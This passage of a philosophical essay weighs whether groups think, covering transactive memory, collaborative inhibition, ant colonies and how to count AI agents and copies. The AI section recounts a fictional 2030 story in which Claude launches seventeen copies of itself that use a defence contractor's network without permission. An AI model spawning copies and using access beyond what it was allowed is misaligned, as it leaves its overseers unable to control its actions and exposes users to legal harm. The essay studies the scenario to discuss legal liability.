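Here "lifting" means only that the piano goes up, and "agent" means someone who helps to bring that about. The two lines differ only in the order of the first two brackets. In the first, each person is an agent of their own event, and in the second, everyone is an agent of the same event. Neither line includes a further agent made up of all of us. Ludwig reads "We solved the crossword" in the same way, and adds that for people to do something together intentionally, each person must intend to do it with the others, according to a shared plan.

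He then reconstructs the argument for group cognition as follows: a group did something, an individual who did it would need a certain property, so the group has that property. This form of argument is invalid because it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A person who lifts a piano alone is the agent of the lifting, but when several people lift it together, the group is not itself the agent.

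Ludwig argues that the principle of parity does not fill the gap on either of two readings. On a thin reading, a group and a person go through the same process if they give the same output for the same input. The colouring group easily meets this standard. But what happens between input and output also matters. If one pupil works out that 17 × 23 is 391 and another copies the answer from her neighbour, only the first has done any arithmetic.

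A thick reading also requires the steps in between to match. We would then have to imagine 38 people's separate choices going on inside one person's head, and Ludwig asks why that strange process would count as that person's thinking. Imagining the steps in a head is unnecessary if we already know that they amount to thinking, and it won't tell us whether they do if we don't.

Ludwig makes a similar point about groups that can do what no member can. Suppose one mathematician spends her life on a problem, a second takes it up after she dies, and a third solves it after the second dies. Together they solved a problem none of them could have solved alone, but they were never all alive at the same time, so there was no moment when a group thought could have occurred.

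Ludwig is right that the parity principle doesn't prove that groups have cognition. The principle still gives us a reason not to reject group cognition merely because it is spread over several bodies. Ludwig doesn't reject it on that ground, and he isn't a "demergentist", since he grants that a group could in principle be a thinker. He can fairly ask for evidence that any actual group thinks.

### Memory in couples

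People who live together often divide the work of remembering. For example, one person may know when the bills are due while another knows where the candles are. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called such a system a transactive memory. Each person remembers some of the information and has a rough idea of what the others know.

In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) tested whether couples have a system like this by trying to disrupt it. They recruited 59 couples at a university in Texas who had been dating exclusively for at least three months. They kept some people with their partners and paired others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences, such as "Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur," and had to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. The sentences came from seven categories, including food, history and television.

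The pairs expected to take the test together, but they weren't allowed to discuss the sentences as they studied. The experimenters told some pairs which categories each person should remember and gave the other pairs no such instruction. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners separated and each wrote down what they remembered. A pair scored a point for each item that at least one of them recalled.

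| Average number of items recalled | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Pairs of strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Without instructions, the couples recalled almost four more items than the strangers. Wegner and colleagues admit that this difference is "not particularly robust". It was statistically significant in a test only for a difference in the predicted direction (*p* < 0.05), but a test for a difference in either direction would have given a *p* of about 0.10. There is much stronger evidence that instructions affected couples and strangers differently (*p* < 0.003). Strangers who received instructions recalled 2.5 more items than strangers who didn't, while couples who received them recalled over seven fewer than couples who didn't.

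Huebner, in *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, reports that without instructions, partners recalled mostly different items from each other, while strangers overlapped more. A pair's score is the number of different items they recall between them, so an item both recall counts once. If each person recalls 20 items and 12 are the same, the pair scores 28. If only 9 are the same, the pair scores 31, although each person still recalls 20.

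The score therefore isn't aggregative, because replacing one partner with someone who has an equally good memory for the wrong things would lower it. But the partners didn't discuss the sentences as they studied or help each other recall them. The couples' advantage, if it was real, seems to have come from what each partner already believed about the other. On average, partners agreed about which of them knew more in 5.52 of the seven categories. Strangers, who had to compare themselves with a typical member of the opposite sex, agreed in 4.04, and chance would give 3.5. This fits Ludwig's account of transactive memory, in which individuals store and retrieve the information, and a further memory belonging to the pair explains nothing.

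The harm done by the instructions looks more like evidence of a group memory. Making someone use a new scheme for information they have already organised tends to interfere with their memory, so psychologists can treat the interference as a sign that the information was organised. Huebner presents Wegner's result as the same effect in a group. But Wegner and colleagues explain it by what each partner did. Suppose Tom usually remembers facts about food and Ana remembers history, and the experimenter tells them to do the reverse. If Tom lapses and studies the food items while Ana follows the instructions, both learn about food and neither learns the history. The experimenter did disrupt an arrangement between them, but it consisted of two people's habits.

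Huebner defends group memory within limits. He thinks that people sometimes reconstruct a shared past so closely together that the memory is distributed across them, and he compares them to computers that each keep a directory of what the others store. When a partner dies, he says, the survivor may feel sure of knowing something but be unable to recall it, like someone following a link to a web page that no longer exists. The comparison is a good one, but someone who has lost an address book may feel much the same, and few people would say that the owner and the book had shared a memory.

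Huebner accepts that Wegner gave only a rough sketch of how such a system works. Theiner (2013), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argues that explaining the mechanism would not make group memory any less real. That seems right, since a person's memory is no less real because neuroscientists can explain it. Ludwig raises a different objection, that once we have described the partners' skills and how they prompt each other, there is nothing left for the group's memory to explain.

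### Groups that recall less than they could

Wegner's experiment compared couples with strangers, but it didn't compare people remembering together with the same number of people remembering alone. Weldon and Bellinger made that comparison in 1997 and found that groups recalled less than people working separately did when their answers were pooled. Psychologists call this deficit collaborative inhibition. *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds*, a column by Cooke, Goldstone and Rajaram written for a psychology convention in 2025, describes it as well established.

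A group's recall score is easy to misread because it can be compared with either one member's score or the number of different words that the members recall separately. Suppose three people study 40 words and each recalls 15 alone. Their lists overlap, so together the lists contain 27 different words. If the three had recalled the words as a group instead, they might have produced 22. That is seven more than any member recalled alone, but five fewer than their separate lists contained.

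A likely reason is that people retrieve words in their own order, and hearing someone else's words makes them lose their place. The effect can last after the group has broken up. Cooke and colleagues report that people later find it harder to recognise some of the words they failed to recall in the group. So the interaction has changed individual memories, and an individual-level explanation can include both the interruption and this change.

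Collaborative inhibition also shows that a group can fail Wimsatt's tests for aggregativity without being any closer to one mind than people working separately. The group's recall is not aggregative, because it depends on how the members affect one another. But in this case the members distract each other, so their organisation makes the group's recall worse.

Other effects of remembering together are helpful. Members correct one another's mistakes, remind one another of things they had forgotten, and give one another cues. Sutton, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering*, give an example from their interviews with older couples. A husband and wife were talking about their honeymoon some 40 years earlier, and neither could immediately name a show they had seen. The husband thought it might have been a musical. The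 wife said John Hanson was in it, and the husband then said "Desert Song". She recognised the title at once and said she hadn't been able to remember it.

The title was presumably already in the husband's memory, and his wife's remark helped him find it. If a poster of John Hanson had prompted him instead, we wouldn't say that he and the poster had remembered the show together. His wife did more than a poster could, because she was trying to remember too, chose what to mention, and could confirm the answer. Even so, two people's memories and a short conversation are enough to explain how they arrived at the title.

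Sutton and colleagues accept that such cases entail no particular view about whether memory is really distributed, and that a theorist can go on treating one person's words as a cue to another person's memory. But they think doing so every time would be "uneconomical and unrevealing". They also put less weight on parity than Theiner does. They are interested in how people and things with different abilities complement each other, whether or not what happens between two spouses resembles what happens in a brain.

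This approach avoids much of Ludwig's criticism but gives up the conclusion he was criticising. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who hold that cognition takes place in brains, say they completely agree with the point about complementarity. They deny only that it makes the process between the spouses cognitive. Since both sides expect the wife's remark to help, interviews like this one can't show which side is right.

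Couples do not always benefit from remembering together. Theiner and Sutton (2014), in *The collaborative emergence of group cognition*, write that the benefits of thinking together arise only in some forms of cooperation and "in surprisingly fragile conditions". Barnier, Klein and Harris (2018), in *Transactive memory in small intimate groups*, list how to measure genuine emergence as one of the main unsolved problems in research on couples. If a couple recalled more together than their separate lists contained, that would show that talking had helped, but a further argument would be needed to show that the memory belonged to the couple.

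### Roles that nobody assigned

Memory experiments often give everyone the same job. Roberts and Goldstone designed a game to test whether people would take on different roles without talking to each other. A computer picks a target number from 51 to 100, and each player enters a number from 0 to 50. The computer adds up the entries and tells everyone how far the total is from the target. The players try again until the total matches the target.

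The difficulty is that everyone hears the same news. Suppose three players each enter 20 and the target is 75, so they are 15 too low. If each of them adds 15, the total jumps to 105 and they are 30 too high. If each then subtracts 30, they are 60 too low. They would do much better if one player made the whole correction and the others stayed put. More generally, if player *i* corrects a fraction *rᵢ* of the error, then

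next error = (1 − *R*) × current error, where *R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃

The group hits the target on the next round when *R* is 1. This happens if three players each correct a third of the error, or if one player corrects all of it and the other two do nothing.

According to Ludwig, the experiment had 106 participants in 18 groups. Over repeated rounds, some players came to react strongly to the feedback and others hardly at all. Cooke and colleagues report that these roles differed more in large groups than in small ones, and that groups with more differentiated roles reached the target faster.

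This is good evidence that a group can become better organised without a plan, as the men on the *Palau* did when they divided up their sums. It is odd evidence for a group mind, because the groups did worse as they got bigger. Someone who played alone and could enter any number would need only two rounds. They could enter 0 in the first, see how far short they were, and enter that number in the second. Theiner and colleagues can't say that the group has an ability its members lack, so they have to rely on how the group improved.

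Ludwig replies that "the group learned" means only that each member learned how to contribute better, given what the others were doing. This seems to cover the case well. He adds that if the players improved without trying to, they got better at the game but did not learn how to play it better. That is too strict, since children learn the grammar of their language without trying to. His reply doesn't need this claim, though, because people who learn without trying still learn individually.

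Cooke studies teams that have roles from the start. The US Navy began a programme on decision-making under stress after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and psychologists working on it asked for her help. At the time, researchers expected a team to do well if its members had similar mental models, or ideas of how a task or team works, but the results were mixed. As teams improved, their patterns of communication changed, but their members' mental models didn't become more alike. Training people in one another's jobs didn't produce the predicted gains, but disrupting a team's usual ways of interacting made it more adaptable.

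Cooke concludes that team cognition is an activity, consisting largely of communication, and that researchers should measure it in the team as a whole. Her results count against the crude individualist theory that a good team is several people with the same thoughts. A surgeon and a nurse, for example, don't need to know all the same things. But a better individualist theory would describe who tells what to whom and when, which is what Cooke measures. If "team cognition" is her name for that communication, then teams have it, but Ludwig would say that this definition makes the claim trivial.

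Cooke and colleagues end their column by saying that one can't deduce what a group will do from its members' "independently considered capabilities". An individualist should agree, because predicting what a group will do also requires knowing how each member responds to the others, which is still a fact about individuals. For example, the three players in the guessing game might all have corrected the whole error when playing alone, and someone who knew only that would have predicted that they would do very badly together.

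### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues argued in 2010 that groups show a similar pattern. In their studies, a group's performance on one kind of task helped to predict its performance on quite different ones. This "collective intelligence" was related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns in conversation. It was not strongly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the most intelligent member.

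Later researchers questioned both parts of the claim. Credé and Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and doubted that it supported a single general factor. In the same year, Bates and Gupta reported experiments in which the members' own intelligence accounted for most of the differences between groups. A 2021 meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, supported the factor and found that the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

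The dispute over members' intelligence matters because a general factor could appear even if members had no influence on one another. Suppose every group hands in the work of its best member. If some people are good at everything, groups that contain such a person will score highly on every task, and the groups' scores will show a general factor that reflects only individual intelligence. If Riedl and colleagues are right, the factor reflects more than that, and employers have a good reason to look at how a team talks as well as whom they hire.

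It would still be a mistake to infer from a general factor that a group thinks. The factor describes how groups differ from one another. It isn't a belief or a memory, and it doesn't show what goes on inside any group. We think that people with high test scores are intelligent partly because we already know that people think, but whether groups think is the question we are trying to answer. Ludwig's reply applies easily here, since several people can be consistently good at producing results together, just as a crew of removal men can be good at lifting both pianos and wardrobes.

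### When the members are simple

All of these experiments involve people, whose many thoughts can explain what the group does. The members of an ant colony know much less. Opponents of group minds who say that a group's thoughts merely repeat its members' thoughts may have a weaker case when the members have so few.

Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared single ants with whole colonies choosing a new nest. Single ants chose worse among many nests than between two, but colonies chose about equally well in both cases. In a colony, each ant needs to visit only a few of the nests. The colony can compare nests through recruitment, as a honeybee swarm does. Suppose, for example, that an ant that has found a good nest recruits two others every hour, an ant that has found a poor one recruits only one, and the recruits do the same. If one ant starts at each nest, the good nest will have 27 ants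 after three hours and the poor one will have 8.

In research published around the start of 2025, Dreyer and colleagues had ants and people solve the same puzzle at different scales by moving a large T-shaped load through narrow openings between chambers. Ants did better in larger groups. People usually did better than ants, but groups of people did not improve on individuals in the same way, and they did worse when the experimenters restricted communication. The researchers thought that groups with restricted communication settled for the most obvious moves because those were the easiest to agree on.

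Dreyer and colleagues credit the group of ants with a short-term memory. Because the ants coordinate their pulling, the load keeps moving in roughly the same direction after it hits a wall, which helps the group find the next opening. The group's state preserves a trace of what it has just been doing, and this trace affects what it does next. That is more than anyone has shown about Microsoft's intention. But a heavy ball also keeps rolling in the direction someone pushed it, and we don't call that memory. The ants' trace is a better candidate for memory because it helps them solve a problem, though each ant may only be responding to the forces it feels through the load.

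Ludwig's account of joint action doesn't fit these cases neatly. He says that a group solves a problem when its members intentionally contribute to a solution, but an ant probably doesn't intend to get a load through a maze. He accepts that groups like this don't solve problems at all. His main example is people making paths across a lawn. They prefer short routes, but they also prefer to walk where others have already flattened the grass, and unused paths grow over. This is stigmergy, in which the traces that individuals leave guide whoever comes next.

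Under the right conditions, the paths connect all the buildings with close to the shortest possible total length. Finding the shortest network is a hard mathematical problem. For four buildings at the corners of a 100-metre square, paths along three sides total 300 metres, and paths along the two diagonals total 283. The shortest network has two junctions inside the square and totals about 273 metres. Theiner and colleagues say that the walkers solve this problem as a group, although none of them needs to know about it.

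Ludwig answers that whatever paths appear on the lawn will solve some problem that somebody could have set. Unless someone has the problem and is trying to solve it, the success is an accident, as it would be if someone with a mortgage due tripped over a treasure chest. This is more convincing for the lawn than for ants, because natural selection has presumably favoured colonies that choose good nests, so their success is no accident. Ludwig replies that the beauty of evolutionary explanations is that they show how behaviour can look intelligent when nobody represents a goal, and so they explain the intelligence away.

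That reply could overreach in the way that critics say Rupert's argument does. Neurons are even simpler than ants, but nobody concludes that people aren't intelligent. Ludwig can say that a person represents her goals and a colony doesn't, but how little each ant knows isn't enough to show this.

Occam's razor therefore applies differently to ants. In the example of hiring Sally, Rupert objected to positing a company intention because it seemed to repeat the intentions of the staff. This objection is much weaker for ants, because no ant has a considered preference for one nest over seven others that a colony's preference could repeat. But the razor can also be used against crediting anything with more intelligence than its behaviour requires. If recruitment and a few simple rules explain the choice of nest, that objection is at least as strong for ants as for people. Huebner's restrictions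 also give reasons on both sides. A colony's choice differs in kind from what its members do, which counts in favour of a group state, but it emerges from simple rules, which counts against one.

Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, look for mechanisms that work the same way in individuals and in groups. One is lateral inhibition, in which options compete by suppressing one another until one wins. Neurons can do this within a brain, and members of a group can do it if those who favour one option discourage those who favour another. This is a better argument than the original appeal to parity because Goldstone and Theiner specify which steps have to match. It also resembles the evidence Rupert asked for when he wondered whether scientists could extend their models of individual minds to groups.

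Ludwig could reply that lateral inhibition isn't always part of thinking, since it also happens in the eye, where it sharpens the edges of an image. Finding it in a colony would show that the colony selects one option the way some brain circuits do, but leave open whether the colony represents anything. Ludwig's test for representation is whether it can be wrong. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but he denies that the tree represents how old it is. Suppose that by chance more ants find the poor nest first, and the colony moves there. The colony has made a mistake if the number of ants at a nest represents how good the nest is, but not if the number only carries information, as tree rings do.

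## What counts as the individual among AI agents

People disagree about how many members a group of AI agents has. A company may run thousands of copies of one AI model at the same time, and these might be thousands of individuals, one individual in thousands of places, or no individuals at all. By contrast, people who disagree about whether an ant colony thinks still agree on how many ants are in it.

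### The candidates

Most AI agents run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At least four things could count as the individual:

- the trained model, meaning the fixed set of numbers, called weights, that training produces and every copy uses
- an instance, which is one running copy with its own instructions and history
- an instance together with its tools and memory, such as the programs it can run and the notes it saves
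- a team in which a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, divides up a task and combines the results

An instance isn't a particular machine. A provider may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares an instance to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world keep track of the cart, but it is a real thing that shoppers can fill and come back to.

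The philosopher David Chalmers asked in 2025 what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. His answer, according to the Simons Foundation's talk announcement *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let him say that something behaves as if it had beliefs without saying that it really has them.

According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, Chalmers wants the individual to be a single system that actually does the processing, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent quasi-beliefs that match the ones it seems to have. The model is a poor fit because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different conversations. An instance fits better, but providers sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, for example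 to one that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances that take over the same conversation from one another. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like.

Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing with a mind lasts through even one conversation. The model produces each token in a separate run, called a forward pass, and he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues instead that a character with a mind could persist even though several instances help produce it.

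Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that a forward pass also draws on internal results from all the earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the pass that follows 100 earlier tokens has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to them. Some of these connections seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began its line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If the provider had switched models after "His hunger", the new model would have processed the same words without receiving the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude, against Chalmers, that switching models probably replaces one mind with another.

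### One agent or seventeen

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes a fictional story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his slow internet connection, and Claude launches seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's model and several small, cheap ones. Three months later, FBI agents come to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The developer of Kimi K2.5, a real model, says that it can already direct up to 100 sub-agents.

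To punish whichever AI did it, a court would need to know how many there were. Even for the seventeen copies alone, the answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | What to count | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| By model | Sets of weights | 1 |
| By instance | Running copies | 17, or 18 with the Claude that launched them |
| By goals | Coherent bundles of beliefs and desires | Anything from 1 to 17 |

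Arbel and colleagues favour counting agents by their goals, and they require only that something behave as if it had those goals. Suppose twelve of the copies aim for a faster connection, no matter who achieves it, while each of the other five aims only to finish its own test. On one natural reading of the rule, the twelve count as one agent, so there are six agents in total.

Whether copies of an AI count as one agent or many depends on whether their goals are indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. An AI trained to be helpful might have the goal that the user gets help, whoever gives it, or the indexical goal of giving the help itself. Seventeen copies with the first goal could be one agent, but with the second they would be seventeen agents.

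Arbel and colleagues link their rule to John Locke's idea that mental states belong to the same thinker if they tend to interact as mental states characteristically do. But goals can match without interacting. Two doctors on different continents may both want malaria to end, and hold the same beliefs about how to end it, without having heard of each other. Their beliefs and desires form a coherent bundle, but the doctors are two thinkers by Locke's standard, which is surely right.

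Liability depends on how agents are counted because a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law must punish both, as though they were one agent. Similarly, switching off one copy of an AI is no penalty if sixteen others continue to pursue the same goal.

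This is sensible advice for a court deciding whom to punish, but it isn't a reliable way to count minds. The devoted twins are still two people with two brains, even if they share all the same aims.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the philosophical question by creating "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AIs would run. Claude could give one copy a digital permit to inspect the network and another copy a permit to spend up to $100, and the law would treat what they did with the permits as acts of the corporation. Because AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own. Arbel and colleagues expect such corporations to become coherent agents over time, but at first the seventeen copies would be one agent only in law.

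*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sorts agency into eight types by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A corporation has collective, legal, non-human agency, which Fourie calls conventional. Individual, legal, non-human agency, which a single AI system might have, is controversial. The seventeen copies could belong to either type, so we have to decide how many individuals there are before using the typology.

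A similar problem affects the comparison between organisations and AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021). List points out that both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so we can ask of both whether humans are always responsible for what they do. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or someone had agreed to accept liability. The comparison works well for one company and one AI system. But a swarm of copies is organised like a company, and each copy is an AI system, so the comparison could apply to the swarm, to each copy or to both.

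### Similarity without unity

Suppose each of the seventeen copies has the same ten goals. Listing every copy's goals takes 170 entries, while listing them for a single agent takes ten. This seems to favour treating the copies as a single agent, especially on an approach that Beckmann and Butlin attribute to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On that approach, we should look for things whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

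But "each of the seventeen has these ten goals" is just as short, and it describes seventeen agents. The description is short because the copies are alike, whether or not they are one agent. A library catalogue can describe seventeen copies of a novel in one entry, and the library still has seventeen books. If each AI copy also had three goals of its own, the full list would have 17 × 13 = 221 entries. Listing the shared goals once would reduce it to 10 + 17 × 3 = 61, but wouldn't establish how many agents there were.

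We would learn more from the single-agent description if the copies adjusted to one another. For example, if the copy testing the router crashed, another might take over the test while a third waited for the result before changing any settings. We couldn't predict this from a list of each copy's aims, because a copy that never heard about the crash would carry on as before.

Copies can also agree without contact, because they share weights. Suppose a model recommends a new router in 90 per cent of its runs on a given question. If seventeen copies answer separately, about fifteen will recommend one. A single flaw in the weights could have produced all fifteen answers, so they aren't independent opinions, and no group has made a decision.

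One way to check whether the copies are influencing each other or merely agree is to tell only one of them that the user bought the router last week. If only that copy changes its advice, the earlier agreement came from what the copies had in common, such as their weights and instructions. If the others change theirs too, and nobody else has told them, information is passing between the copies.

Beckmann and Butlin nevertheless take seriously the idea that similarity could be enough for a single mind. They define a persona as a stable character, such as a helpful assistant, that a model can adopt in many conversations. On what they call the model-persona view, all conversations in which a given model adopts the same persona belong to one mind. They compare this to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once. The copies don't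 know about one another, but Beckmann and Butlin think we can recognise them all as him.

On this view, if one user convinces a copy that some event happened, and another user convinces a different copy that it didn't, a single mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin answer that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind can usually remember her old opinion and why she dropped it, whereas neither copy has access to what the other believes. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this lack of connection is a significant disadvantage.

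### The razor without agreed members

Rupert's argument against group minds relies on everyone agreeing that the members have minds. People disagree about whether AI agents have minds, and this affects each step of the argument differently.

His general rule, that we should tentatively reject group states if they explain nothing that other states don't and nothing else supports them, is as reasonable for AI agents as for people. But the rule isn't specific to groups, so it applies equally to the states of a single copy.

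The next premise is that group states explain nothing that members' states don't already explain. When Microsoft hired Sally, nobody doubted that the committee members had beliefs, but whether AI agents have beliefs is disputed. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, whom Fourie cites, conclude that current language models aren't agents at all, because they lack features of living things such as setting their own boundaries. If they are right, a swarm's members have no beliefs for the swarm's beliefs to repeat. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, "ChatGPT" names a service that runs in many instances and on several models, so we would still need to ask which of these has the beliefs.

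One could also explain everything the seventeen copies write by their weights, instructions and messages, without mentioning beliefs. That would make the beliefs of each copy superfluous, as well as any belief of the swarm. Rupert defended human psychology on the grounds that it captures patterns we would otherwise miss, and people can defend talk of AI beliefs in the same way. Arbel and colleagues reason similarly about an AI that plans a poetry reading and makes many choices no human has considered, writing that the "most parsimonious description is that the AI decided". That may be true, but if seventeen copies had planned the event, "the AI" could mean one copy, the coordinator or the whole team.

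The last premise is that there is no independent reason to believe in group states. Sally has first-person evidence that she has beliefs, so the razor doesn't rule them out. A copy of Claude can write "I think the router is faulty", but it learned to write such sentences from text by people, so this is much weaker evidence of belief. A coordinator can also write "I" in a report on work that the whole team did, so such sentences don't favour individual copies over teams.

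The argument therefore no longer counts against groups in particular. The swarm's beliefs look redundant if we first ascribe beliefs to the copies, but the copies' beliefs look redundant if we start with the swarm, or with a persona that all the copies share. Someone who wanted to assume as few minds as possible would also prefer one mind to seventeen. Nobody can use the razor that way in a dispute about people, because declaring a committee to be one mind doesn't reduce the number of minds on it.

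None of this is evidence that swarms have minds. An individualist also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on parsimony. Within a copy, thousands of internal connections carry information from each token to later ones, while separate copies usually exchange only text and files. A single copy is therefore a stronger candidate than a swarm by Rupert's own test, which looks for a lasting and integrated set of mechanisms. This argument depends on how engineers build the systems today, and it would be weaker if they let copies share their internal states directly.

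### Copies, helpers and equals

The case for a group mind among AI agents depends on how the agents are connected. The table applies the four claims from the beginning to three ways of connecting them.

| Arrangement | Works jointly | Is an agent | Has its own cognitive states | Is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that never communicate | No | Only on a very lenient test | No, unless similarity is enough | No evidence |
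| A coordinator with helpers | Yes | Plausible, but the agent may be the coordinator alone | Possible, with shared notes as the best candidate | No evidence |
| Different models exchanging messages as equals | Yes | Only if they keep to a common goal | Possible, with a jointly made plan as the best candidate | No evidence |

Suppose seventeen copies each improve the internet connection of a different household. They don't work jointly, because what each does has no effect on the others. They could still pass a test of only whether a single agent would make the same choices, even if the test is based on causal abstraction. If each copy does the best it can for its own household, then together they do the best possible for all seventeen, just as one agent with that goal would. Seventeen shopkeepers in different towns, each maximising their own profit, would pass in the same way, so a group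 can pass such a test without being integrated at all.

A coordinator's helpers may only be its tools, even though they all work jointly and it is natural to say that they pursue a goal. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the small models in their story might be best understood as "appendages" of the larger ones. Huebner's restriction on groups that a few powerful members set up for their own goals is also a reason not to posit a further agent here. One could test whether the goal is only the coordinator's by replacing the coordinator halfway through. If the new one reads the team's notes and continues with the same plan, and the helpers' findings can still lead the team to drop that plan, the goal belongs less to any particular coordinator.

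The notes might then count as the team's memory, although an individualist would say they are only something the members read and write, like a ship's log. The same issue arises with a single agent. An instance can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long task it may save notes for a fresh instance to continue from. If this is still the same agent, one agent can consist of two copies and a file. A coordinator and a helper that share a file are also two copies and a file, but they run at the same time. Someone who counts the successive copies as one agent therefore has to explain why simultaneous copies would be two.

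When different models exchange messages as equals, shared weights can't explain their agreement. Similar training data still might, but agreement that appears only after they exchange messages is better evidence that they influenced each other than it would be among copies of one model. The models may also produce a plan that none of them had at first. This is joint work, but not necessarily anything more. Fourie notes that Michael Bratman explains shared agency through interlocking individual plans, without a group mind.

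A group chat between Claude and GPT is a problem for Chalmers's view that a conversational partner is a thread. On that view, one model can take over a transcript from another and the partner remains the same. Claude and GPT also take turns adding to a single transcript. If taking over the transcript were enough to keep the partner the same, they would be one partner. Chalmers could answer that a partner must also have coherent quasi-beliefs, and that Claude and GPT may disagree. But then they might become one partner simply by coming to agree, whereas two people don't become one person by settling an argument. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this result because they hold that different models are different minds.

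None of the three arrangements gives a reason to think the group is conscious. In 2021 List called the case for giving conscious AI systems a stronger moral status "very hypothetical". Beckmann and Butlin report Birch's view that if anything here is conscious, the only plausible candidates are a single forward pass and the physical hardware. A forward pass produces one token, and one chip may be processing work for several unrelated teams at once. If Birch is right, any conscious subjects in a data centre would not correspond to a copy, a coordinator or a team.

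## Experiments and incidents with AI agents that coordinate

Copies of one AI model often act alike without influencing one another, so agreement among AI agents is poor evidence that they form anything more than a set of similar individuals. Some researchers instead look for synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone.

### Two switches and a light

Many hallways have a light with a switch at each end. In one common arrangement, the light is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position. Suppose someone sets each switch by tossing a fair coin. You can tell whether the light is on by looking at both switches, but if you look at only one, the chance that the light is on is still one half.

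The switches work like two random bits, *A* and *B*, and the light, *D*, shows whether they differ. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

*I*(*A*; *D*) = 0

*I*(*B*; *D*) = 0

*I*(*A* and *B*; *D*) = 1 bit

Each switch alone gives no information, so the whole bit is synergy. The opposite is redundancy. If two thermometers in a room always agree, either one gives you all the information that both do.

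An electronic gate made of a few transistors can do the same job as the two switches, and its inputs have one bit of synergy about its output. Nobody thinks the gate has goals or beliefs, so synergy isn't enough for a mind. It may not be necessary for an agent either. If every member of a team knew the whole plan and could carry it out alone, the team would have a lot of redundancy and perhaps little synergy, but it might still pursue its goal reliably. Synergy does show that the parts' contributions don't simply add up, which is also what the tests for aggregativity check.

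### A guessing game for ten language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a version of a number-guessing game that Roberts and Goldstone had tried with people. Players can't communicate, and they enter whole numbers that have to add up to a hidden target. Riedl's agents don't know how many others are playing, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

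Here too, agents that all react alike do badly. Suppose the target is 64 and ten agents all choose the same whole number in each round. If they all say 6, the total is 60, and if they all say 7, it is 70. They could alternate between 6 and 7 forever, because ten equal whole numbers can't add up to 64. They could reach 64 if six said 6 and four said 7, but nobody can tell them which four should say 7.

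Riedl's main experiments used groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They tested three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One agent drew on its persona's experience of "corraling cattle".

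One of his measures asks whether the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the agents' separate guesses do:

score = *I*(group's error now; group's next error) − the sum, over all agents, of *I*(agent's guess now; group's next error)

A positive score indicates synergy. Suppose the group's error carries 0.6 bits about its next error. If each of the ten guesses carries 0.02 bits, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. But if each guess carries 0.1 bits, the score is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, even if all ten carry the same 0.1 bits and the formula has counted them ten times. Redundancy among the guesses can therefore make the score negative even when there is synergy.

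A second measure tests pairs of agents for synergy about what each pair will do next. A third measure shows how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the guesses of the best pair among them.

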